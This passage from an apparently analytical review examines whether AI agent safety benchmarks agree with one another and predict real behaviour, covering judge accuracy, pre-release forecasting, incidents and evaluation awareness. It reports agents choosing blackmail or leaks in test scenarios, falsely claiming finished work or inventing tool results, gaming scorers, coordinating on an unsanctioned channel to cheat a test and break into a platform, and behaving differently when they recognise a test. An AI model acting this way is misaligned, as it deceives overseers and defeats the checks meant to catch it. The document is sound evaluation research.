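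The audit by Wang and colleagues provides that support. It includes 18 models with scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table gives the ranks of seven of them, with 1 as the safest. The R-Judge ranks are based on specificity, which measures how well a model recognizes safe records.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Nova-Lite | 2 | 5 | 5 |
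| Mistral-Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Only o3-mini and Nova-Lite ranked in the top six on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge, so a developer's choice of benchmark could decide whether it looked like the best candidate or the worst. Unreliable scores don't explain the disagreement, because the split-half reliabilities of 0.96 or higher would allow correlations of up to about 0.96. The observed correlations were +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm.

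That last pair correlated at −0.64 with only seven models. With 18 models, the apparent trade-off did not reappear on any of the other R-Judge measures. It had seemed plausible because a model cautious enough to refuse harmful tasks might also flag harmless records as dangerous.

A correlation of −0.64 among seven models has a 95% interval from −0.94 to 0.22, by the approximate method used for the surgical studies. The interval includes zero, so the correlation alone does not show that the scores are related. If seven models' scores on two benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation will still be at least 0.5 in one direction or the other about a quarter of the time, as the audit's random draws also showed. Three benchmarks make three pairs, and if the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one such correlation would be 1 − 0.75³ = 58%.

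The sample is also small, at eighteen models. The interval around the estimate of +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out a single developer's models gives estimates from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. The audit therefore rules out a close match between R-Judge and AgentHarm, but not a moderate relationship in either direction.

### The strongest agreement

The closest match in the audit was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Wang and colleagues took 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT collection and put each into three published templates designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Models answered in text, without tools. Across 19 models, safety scores on the two tests correlated at +0.72 after adjusting for scores on the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA.

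The 95% interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, because the team resampled whole developers rather than single models. This is reasonable because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. An earlier version of the test used one template and gave a correlation of only +0.50. Half of the models refused every request in that version, so their scores could not differ. Adding two templates removed this range restriction.

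Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their agreement is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Some of the discriminant evidence also fits. After the same adjustment, the jailbreak score correlated only weakly with R-Judge specificity (−0.11) and InjecAgent (+0.21). AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation with how often models refused harmless prompts that looked dangerous, so a general habit of refusing is a less likely explanation for the agreement.

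OpenAI models graded both tests, which could still have inflated the correlation. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by a Gemini model, and the correlation fell only slightly, to +0.67. Missing data are a more serious problem. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would drop to +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

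The tests are not interchangeable, even with a correlation of 0.72. After controlling for measured capability, they would put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 76% of the time. Checklists and global ratings of clinical skills agreed with each other about as closely.

### Why different benchmarks need not agree

The benchmarks test different things, so the low correlations between them do not prove that they are bad. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises danger in someone else's work, InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys a third party, and AgentHarm tests whether it obeys a malicious user. Wang and colleagues did not expect these benchmarks to agree, and say that disagreement does not make any of them invalid.

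Desai and colleagues make a similar point with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, such as heartbeat and breathing, that need not correlate. Safety could be a composite of this kind, but nobody would report a newborn's heartbeat alone as its Apgar score. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the composite and how much each part counts.

The disagreement is evidence against using one benchmark's result as "the safety score" of a model. Averaging the ranks doesn't solve the problem, since Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo both have an average rank of 12 in the table above, although one came first on AgentHarm and the other fifteenth. A developer has reason to look first at results on injected instructions if the agent will read email from strangers, or on harmful tasks if it will take requests from the public.

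AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to injected instructions, so their results ought to agree, but nobody has shown whether they do. The audit had AgentDojo scores for only five models, and almost every InjecAgent score in the 12-model comparison was zero.

Two sound benchmarks of the same behaviour could also disagree because their test conditions differ. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 210 office tasks under 16 sets of working conditions, varying whether the simulated boss, the fellow agents and the agent's stored memories encouraged caution or rule-breaking. The share of runs with an unsafe outcome was 26.7% under neutral conditions and 67.3% when both the boss and the fellow agents pushed for shortcuts.

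The order of the models changed too. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate under neutral conditions (33.8%, against 30.0% for GPT-5.2), although a gap that small could be chance. With a reckless boss and careful colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than Gemini (60.7% against 51.0%). Two benchmarks that set these conditions differently could rank the two models in opposite orders even if neither benchmark contained an error.

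### Who counts the violations

Benchmarks can also disagree because they score agents differently. Li and colleagues found that 28 of the 40 agent benchmarks use fixed rules, including programs that check the final state of the environment. Seven use an AI model as judge, four combine methods, and one uses criteria that people wrote for each task.

A program can reliably check whether money left an account, but it is much worse at deciding whether a written summary misled the user. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, uses a model to judge 90 of its 100 tasks because simple text checks often fail on free-form answers. A model judge can handle such answers, but its verdicts are also measurements and need to be checked against human judgments.

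Workerville has one of the more careful checks. It uses three judges, one each for unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations, and work that falls short of what the user asked for. Each judge reads the record of a run along with three similar cases that people have already decided. To test the judges, three experts independently labelled new records, then settled their disagreements, until each judge had 100 safe and 100 unsafe records. The judges matched the experts' labels on 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% of these records.

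These accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because Luo and colleagues tried three models as judges and chose the one that did best on the same records. The figures also cover only whether the judges correctly labelled each run safe or unsafe, not how well they counted individual violations. In one run, an agent repeated the same unauthorised procedure five times, sending five emails outside the organisation and moving 600 units of money, while claiming in its messages that it was preserving controls. The accuracy figures treat this as one unsafe run, although it contains many violations.

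The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on how common violations are. For the third Workerville judge, the published accuracy and F1 imply that it caught 99 or 100 of the 100 unsafe records and wrongly flagged 9 or 10 of the safe ones. Suppose it catches 99% and wrongly flags 9%. If an agent's true rate of unsafe runs is 10%, the judge will report

0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.09 = 18%

and nearly half of its alarms will be false. For an agent with a true rate of 50%, it will report 54%. The order of the two agents is right, but a fivefold difference has become a threefold one.

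Other judges give more false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, compared a judge's verdicts with one person's labels. The Workerville row in the table is for the third judge.

| Source | Verdicts checked | Judged unsafe | Confirmed by people | Unsafe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 200 | 108 or 110 | 99 or 100 | 1 or 0 |
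| *ShellBench*, safety criteria | 101 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, answers using memory | 855 | 287 | 175 | 2 |

In the last row, the violation rate would be 34% based on the judge's verdicts and 21% based on the person's. As in the Yale trial of simulator training, some of the overall agreement is due to chance. On the *ShellBench* safety criteria, the judge's verdicts matched people's in 91 of 101 cases (90%), but about 75% would have matched by chance, given how often each gave a "pass". Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.6. For all of the benchmark's criteria together, kappa is 0.75.

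AI judges sometimes under-report safety problems rather than erring towards caution, so no standard correction will work. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), two AI judges recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did. Accuracy also varies with the kind of violation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with people on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people about which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment, but had trouble deciding from a long log whether it had followed its instructions.

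### How often developers check

Comparisons between benchmarks are still uncommon. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 53.4% presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, though this could be as little as an argument that the design reflected what users want. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

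Bean and colleagues found that, of the benchmarks that defined the quality they measured, 47.8% used a definition that experts dispute. They give "harmlessness" as an example. If two developers define it differently, their benchmarks may give conflicting results even when both work as intended.

Most of these benchmarks do not test agents. The percentages are also approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Medical educators have a similar record despite their longer history, since fewer than a third of the studies in Cook and Hatala's review compared scores with a separate measure.

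## Agent test scores and behaviour outside the test

To find out whether a benchmark score predicts what agents do elsewhere, researchers need to measure the same models outside the benchmark. Few can do this in real use, because users' conversations and agents' logs are private, so most have used another test instead.

### Task success and blackmail

Besides the jailbreak test, Wang and colleagues compared the benchmark scores in their audit with two outside tests. One consists of 40 customer service tasks for an online shop, taken from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes. In the other, each model makes 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it can use blackmail or leak information. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or a leak in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

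The table shows how three safety scores correlated with each test after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA. Higher is better on every measure, and each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

| Safety score | Task success (95% interval) | Avoiding blackmail and leaks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) |
| InjecAgent resistance | +0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) |
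| AgentHarm safety | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) |

None of the six correlations is significant, but that means something different in each column. Completing a customer's order is not a safety outcome, so if a safety score still predicted it after the adjustment, the score would probably be picking up some competence that the knowledge tests miss. The maker of a safety benchmark should therefore hope for a correlation near zero. For blackmail and leaks, a correlation near zero would be bad news, because a developer who chooses a model for its high safety score presumably expects it to avoid blackmail as well.

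With only 18 models, however, the audit could easily have missed a real relationship. On the z scale used for the surgical correlations, the standard error is 1/√15 = 0.258. The true correlation would have to be about 0.62 (0.72 on the z scale, or 2.8 standard errors from zero) for the audit to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true correlation were 0.4, that chance would be only about 35%, and raising it to 80% would require about 47 models. For a correlation of 0.24, the pooled figure for simulation scores and patient outcomes, an 80% chance would require more than 130 models.

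The blackmail test is also less reliable than the benchmarks. Scores on its two halves, one on blackmail and one on leaks, correlate only moderately, so the whole test has a reliability of 0.70. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as about 0.33, which is even harder to detect.

The highest figure in the table, +0.37 for R-Judge, falls to +0.04 if balanced accuracy replaces specificity. Models with better MMLU and GPQA scores completed more customer service tasks (+0.60 across 20 models) but, unexpectedly, were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks (−0.44 with avoidance across 21 models). When Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, so it may have been partly due to chance in the first sample.

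### Tasks nobody could practise on

A benchmark score should at least predict how the same agent does on new tasks of a similar kind. A 2025 competition tested this with agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers, for example by diagnosing faults and writing work orders. Teams tuned their agents on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran the best entries on 11 hidden ones (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*). Every team had to use the same language model. Teams could change how the agent drew up its plan in the planning track, and how it carried out the plan in the execution track.

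Although 149 teams registered, far fewer produced entries that the organisers could compare.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. That is too strong, because with 13 entries the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.13 runs from −0.64 to 0.45. The scores are also coarse, since each of the 11 scenarios is worth about 9 points. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 11 on average will vary from one such test to the next by about √(11 × 6/11 × 5/11) = 1.65 scenarios, and its results on two tests will typically differ by about 2.3. It is therefore unremarkable that one leading team fell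 from 8 successes to 5 and two others rose from 5 to 7. Since all the entries used the same model, they may also have differed too little for a strong correlation to appear.

In the planning track, the public ranking held up fairly well on the hidden tasks, but scores fell by 11.3 points on average. The organisers had picked each team's best public result, which favours lucky runs. However, they picked execution entries the same way, and those lost only 1.4 points, so the hidden planning tasks may have been harder. Either way, the public scores were reasonably good for choosing between two planners, but anyone using them to estimate how often a planner would fail, which often matters more for safety, would have been too optimistic.

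The competition measured competence at maintenance work, not safety. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, treats the execution result as only suggestive. To address the general problem, it proposes ranking agents partly by how well their position on one set of tasks predicts their position on another. The mildest check uses held-back tasks of the same kind. A harder one ranks agents on one type of equipment, such as chillers, and tests the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details, none of which should affect how an agent performs if it understood the original tasks.

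Such changes can greatly affect pass rates. On one benchmark in the paper, in which agents predict equipment failures, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. The pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were phrased loosely, as an operator might write them.

The paper also states what would count against its position. Its concern holds only if, among other things, rankings on old and new tasks correlate below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks. This condition is too easy to meet, because unreliable scores lower the correlation even when the underlying order of the agents is exactly the same. If the scores on each set of tasks have a reliability of 0.7, the highest correlation to expect is 0.7. A low correlation is evidence that rankings fail to transfer only if each set of scores is reliable.

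The graders also add noise. On a sample of 30 scenarios from the equipment-failure benchmark, an AI judge's agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while human experts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82. Random mistakes by a judge make a ranking look less stable than it is, but consistent mistakes can make it look more stable, because a judge that favours a certain style of answer will also favour it on the hidden tasks.

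Hidden tasks are still test tasks, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting their rankings to results in working plants, such as how often operators override the agent or how many false alarms it raises.

### What models say they would do

In many safety tests, the model doesn't act but only answers questions about what it would do in a described situation, or which action is right. In one questionnaire, the model is given the role of a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Choosing the second option shows little more than that the model can recognise the right answer.

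Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's questionnaire answers lack construct validity as evidence about agents. Their example is a model about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model would be told that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. An agent in that position would receive messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email announcing that a new version arrives tomorrow, and nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice.

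The questionnaire allows only a yes or no answer, whereas the agent keeps acting after its first decision. It can do almost anything a remote worker can, through a long series of small steps that may each look harmless, and it sees the result of every step and adapts. The software around the model also supplies memory and a plan, which change how the model reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that anyone who infers an agent's conduct from a questionnaire assumes that none of this makes much difference.

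A test can be useful even if its conditions differ from those outside it. Psychologists accept questionnaires about extraversion because the answers correlate with how people behave. Similarly, the usefulness of questioning models depends on whether their answers correlate with how agents behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that this is still an open question and that their evidence is preliminary.

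In the AgentHarm tests, models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even though no one had tried to defeat their safeguards. Another team found that standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers, which limits what a questionnaire can predict about its behaviour.

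These findings mostly concern how often models misbehave, and they don't show that chat tests rank models in the wrong order. The audit's jailbreak test used only text replies, yet it ranked models much as AgentHarm did. For compliance with harmful requests, a chat test may therefore help a developer choose the more cautious of two models while badly underestimating what either will do with tools.

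The gap between test scores and behaviour outside the test may be wider when the test asks for a moral judgement. The models in ODCV-Bench afterwards judged most of their own violations to be wrong, so they would probably have answered a questionnaire about the same scenarios correctly.

### Forecasts before release and rates afterwards

The closest comparison with real use comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured how often they did. The method has four steps:

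1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI grader check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates it finds are the forecast.
4. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies.

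A random sample of user requests contains each kind of request about as often as users send it, so evaluators don't have to write test questions or estimate how common each kind is. Ordinary violation rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how often the agent has an opportunity to commit a violation, and random sampling deals with much of this problem.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2 was the model before it.

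| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
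| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results was impressive, only 4% too low even though the rate tripled between the two models. The forecast for fabricated facts got the direction of the change wrong. The forecast for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the typical error across all of OpenAI's forecasts was a factor of 1.5. Over 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is limited evidence of accuracy because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will correlate highly with the observed rates.

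The previous model's rates also predict the pattern well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and observed rates, and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used instead of the forecast. The typical error is about 1.5 in both cases. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this simple substitute overall, but they report that it did not.

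The method did better where rates had changed substantially. For the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight cases. For the other nine kinds, it was closer in three. This is an advantage because developers most need warning of large changes. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change, and a developer who always relied on the method would also get worse forecasts for rates that change little.

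#### Comparison with an ordinary safety test

OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Like a benchmark, the set is fixed and yields a failure rate. Williams and colleagues checked whether a change in that rate from one model to the next predicted the direction of the change in ChatGPT's failure rate. They compared nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases.

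| | Replayed conversations | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, all 27 changes | 20 | 16 |
| Direction correct, the 13 changes of 1.5 times or more | 12 | 7 |

Seven out of 13 is about what coin flips would produce. This result is discouraging, and it is the most direct evidence so far on whether a conventional error count predicts how a language model behaves in use.

Three of the six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the test score stayed at zero while the rate in ChatGPT rose, fell and rose again, with a peak of 4.6 in 100,000 replies. Without that category, predictions from the difficult prompts were right in seven of ten cases. A larger or harder set of prompts might have detected the changes, so the result does not show that counting failures on hard cases is hopeless.

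Difficult prompts can also be used to forecast the rate itself, if earlier releases show how test failures relate to failures in use. For GPT-5.4, forecasts from replayed conversations were closer to the actual rate than those from difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but this result calls for some caution. The team registered its first forecasts before the release and revised them six weeks later, after improving the method but before looking at the outcomes. It then found an error in the forecasts from difficult prompts. Correcting the error made those forecasts stronger, but the team had already seen the outcomes, so the paper does not treat the result as confirmation.

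#### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. The users' messages were exactly right, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A test score can therefore be misleading if the tools and software around the model differ from those in use, even when every question comes from real users.

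This matters most for agents, which depend heavily on tools, but the comparison covers only single replies in ChatGPT and leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For coding agents, the team replayed about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools. A model that tried to tell real sessions from replayed ones did no better than chance once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The team also forecast the rates for a newer model, GPT-5.5, but reported no observed rates to compare with the forecasts.

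Researchers outside the company cannot sample private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the rates in ChatGPT. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats contain few situations where a model could do these things.

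Sheahan and Carroll also report a result that favours artificial tests. They ranked models from several developers by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their replies to WildChat users. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, a tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misconduct such as deception. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, although one used ordinary requests and the other staged provocations. Both may reflect a general tendency to behave well, or they may reflect the models' overall quality, since newer models tended to do better on each. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which is right. They also had to infer some models' names from their release dates.

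All these methods need misbehaviour that is fairly common. OpenAI puts the limit for its own at about one case in 200,000 messages.

### Incidents

Developers may learn of rarer or unfamiliar failures only when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed and paused access.

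If the failures were as new as OpenAI believes, most benchmarks could not have caught them either. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for predefined risks and just two look for unforeseen behaviour. The clean record of earlier models may also have been misleading. According to OpenAI, those models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas the new one often kept trying. The earlier models' restraint was partly a lack of persistence, and it disappeared in a model that could work for longer.

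OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, a kind of evidence most agent benchmarks lack. But it gives no rates, and it changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls in the same period. Any of these changes could have made behaviour safer, whether or not the new tests predict behaviour in use.

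A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated it with the research group Redwood Research. In a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reproduces METR's text, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

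The misconduct therefore happened during a test. If the scorer had accepted the cheating, the agents' scores would have risen, much like the corrupt successes in τ-bench. METR also mentions earlier incidents during training, so there were signs of trouble before July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Such an inquiry can establish what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but not how often agents behave this way.

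It is tempting to calculate a rate anyway. If 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, that is 58%, and with 1,200 independent agents the 95% interval would be only about three percentage points either side. But these agents were reading one another's messages. When the outcomes of n agents in a single group correlate at ρ, the group contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With n = 1,200 and ρ = 0.5, that is 1,200 / 600.5, or about two. The value of 0.5 is only an assumption, but any substantial correlation leads to a similar result. For the purpose of estimating a rate, the attack is closer to one event than to 700.

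An incident also doesn't prove that an earlier test was wrong. An agent that commits a serious violation once in 10,000 tasks will usually pass a test of 300 tasks, but still commit about 100 violations in a million real tasks. An incident does refute the claim that an agent never does something. It can also show how a failure happens, as the missing stitches did in the gastric bypass operations, so testers know what to look for.

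Comparing developers by their incidents requires two further numbers: how many tasks their agents carried out and what share of the incidents anyone noticed. Here are two invented developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 3 | 1 |
| Share of incidents noticed | 50% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents | 6 | 10 |
| Tasks carried out | 10 million | 1 million |
| Estimated incidents per million tasks | 0.6 | 10 |

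Developer B has reported fewer incidents than Developer A, but its agents cause incidents about 17 times as often. Ranking developers by reported incidents would also penalize Developer A for monitoring its agents more closely.

Developers can count tasks from their logs. The share of incidents they notice is harder to estimate, but they can replay known violations and see how many their monitoring catches. OpenAI did this before it restored access to its long-running model, using situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases, but it doesn't say what share they caught.

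## How far findings about surgeons apply to AI agents

The most serious objection to comparing surgeons with agents is that moving rings with long instruments takes motor skill, which an agent doesn't need in order to leave an unsigned payment alone. Motor skill builds up slowly, is hard to fake, and carries over from the box trainer to the patient. Agents rarely break rules out of clumsiness, and in the Unfinished-Bench transcripts, an agent that broke a rule had usually written it down first. The correlation of 0.77 between FLS scores and ratings of real operations is therefore no reason to expect a similar figure for agents.

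One reply is that the comparison concerns how well a score predicts behaviour elsewhere, not the skill itself. A score that mostly tracks seniority misleads a hospital in the same way that a score that mostly tracks capability misleads a developer, and the formula for range restriction is the same whatever skill is measured. This reply supports applying findings about how error counts fail to agents. It gives weaker support for applying findings about where they succeed, because a count may predict surgical performance only because hand skill is stable from one task to the next, and an agent's respect for rules may not be. Testers can use studies of surgeons to decide what to check, but they need studies of agents to estimate how strongly error counts predict agents' behaviour.

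Surgery also has more in common with the work of AI agents than the ring-transfer task suggests. In the 24 children's heart operations, a relaxed attitude to safety was a more common problem than failures of skill or knowledge. Ignoring an approval rule is much more like that attitude than like dropping a ring.

### Skill and willingness

Surgical examiners can treat errors mainly as evidence of a lack of skill, because the surgeon presumably wants the patient to live. An AI agent's error count is harder to interpret because it can reflect either ability or willingness.

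In another respect, counting errors suits agents better than surgeons. A surgeon who drops a plastic ring in a training exercise harms nobody, and the error matters only if it predicts performance in surgery. An agent that releases an unsigned payment in simulated software has made the error the company fears, using the same kind of command it would use at work. Applying the test result to practice therefore requires fewer assumptions, though it still assumes that the agent would do the same with real money.

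Clean records are harder to interpret. Philosophers often analyse a disposition as a conditional, so that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Ten years on a shelf are no evidence of whether the glass is fragile. An agent respects approval rules if it would withhold a payment whenever a required signature was missing, even when the user is impatient or the job is almost finished. A test provides evidence only about the conditions it includes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

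Agent benchmarks sample these conditions unevenly. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks and found that most apply pressure from outside, such as a malicious user or an injected instruction, while fewer test risks arising from the agent's own operation. For example, when the agent's working memory fills up during a long task, its software summarises the older text and may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues describe real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. They also cite tests in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

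Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of short tasks, but in 40% of tasks long enough for the summary to lose the rule. If 5% of its real work is that long, its violation rate at work is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 2.1%

This agent would probably commit no violations on a benchmark of 300 short tasks, which would put the upper bound on its violation rate at about 1%, less than half the true rate of 2.1%. More short tasks would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

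Surgeons' errors also depend on conditions, but the measured changes are smaller than for agents. Surgeons made roughly twice as many errors in the hardest gallbladder removals as in the easiest. In ODCV-Bench, agents doing almost the same analysis committed violations about 15 times as often when it was for a journal article as when it was for a grant renewal. Extrapolating from one office role to another is therefore riskier than extrapolating from a moderately difficult operation to a hard one. Leaving conditions out of a test also makes an error count less reliable, and this effect is larger for agents than for surgeons.

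The conditional analysis also has a well-known difficulty. Foam packing may keep a glass from breaking when it is struck, but the foam only masks the glass's fragility. Similarly, if an agent behaves well because it recognises a test, the test may mask a disposition to behave badly.

### Recognising a test

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to ask models whether a record comes from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The chance that a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. These figures are closer to an upper limit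 on what models notice unprompted, because a model that misses a test when asked about it probably would not have noticed it alone.

Some of models' ability to detect tests is only familiarity with the format of exam questions. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open models could detect tests better than chance. When they varied the format separately from the purpose, several of the better models dropped to about chance. Gemma2-9B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.68 to 0.51.

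Testers can also count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, that show why this measure can mislead:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
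| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The second row alone would make the newer model look less aware of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that internal activity in six open models distinguished tests from real conversations, although at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness.

Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable substitute. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict from the model's internal activity when the sign would appear. The sign also worked poorly in agent tasks. Even with instructions explicitly identifying the interaction as an evaluation, it appeared in only 6.3% of AgentHarm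 runs, compared with 93.9% of answers to StrongREJECT's forbidden requests. Its absence from an agent's answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not recognise a test.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An agent's recognition that it is being tested undermines an error count only if the agent acts on it, and the evidence on whether agents do so is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%, and another study in which voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

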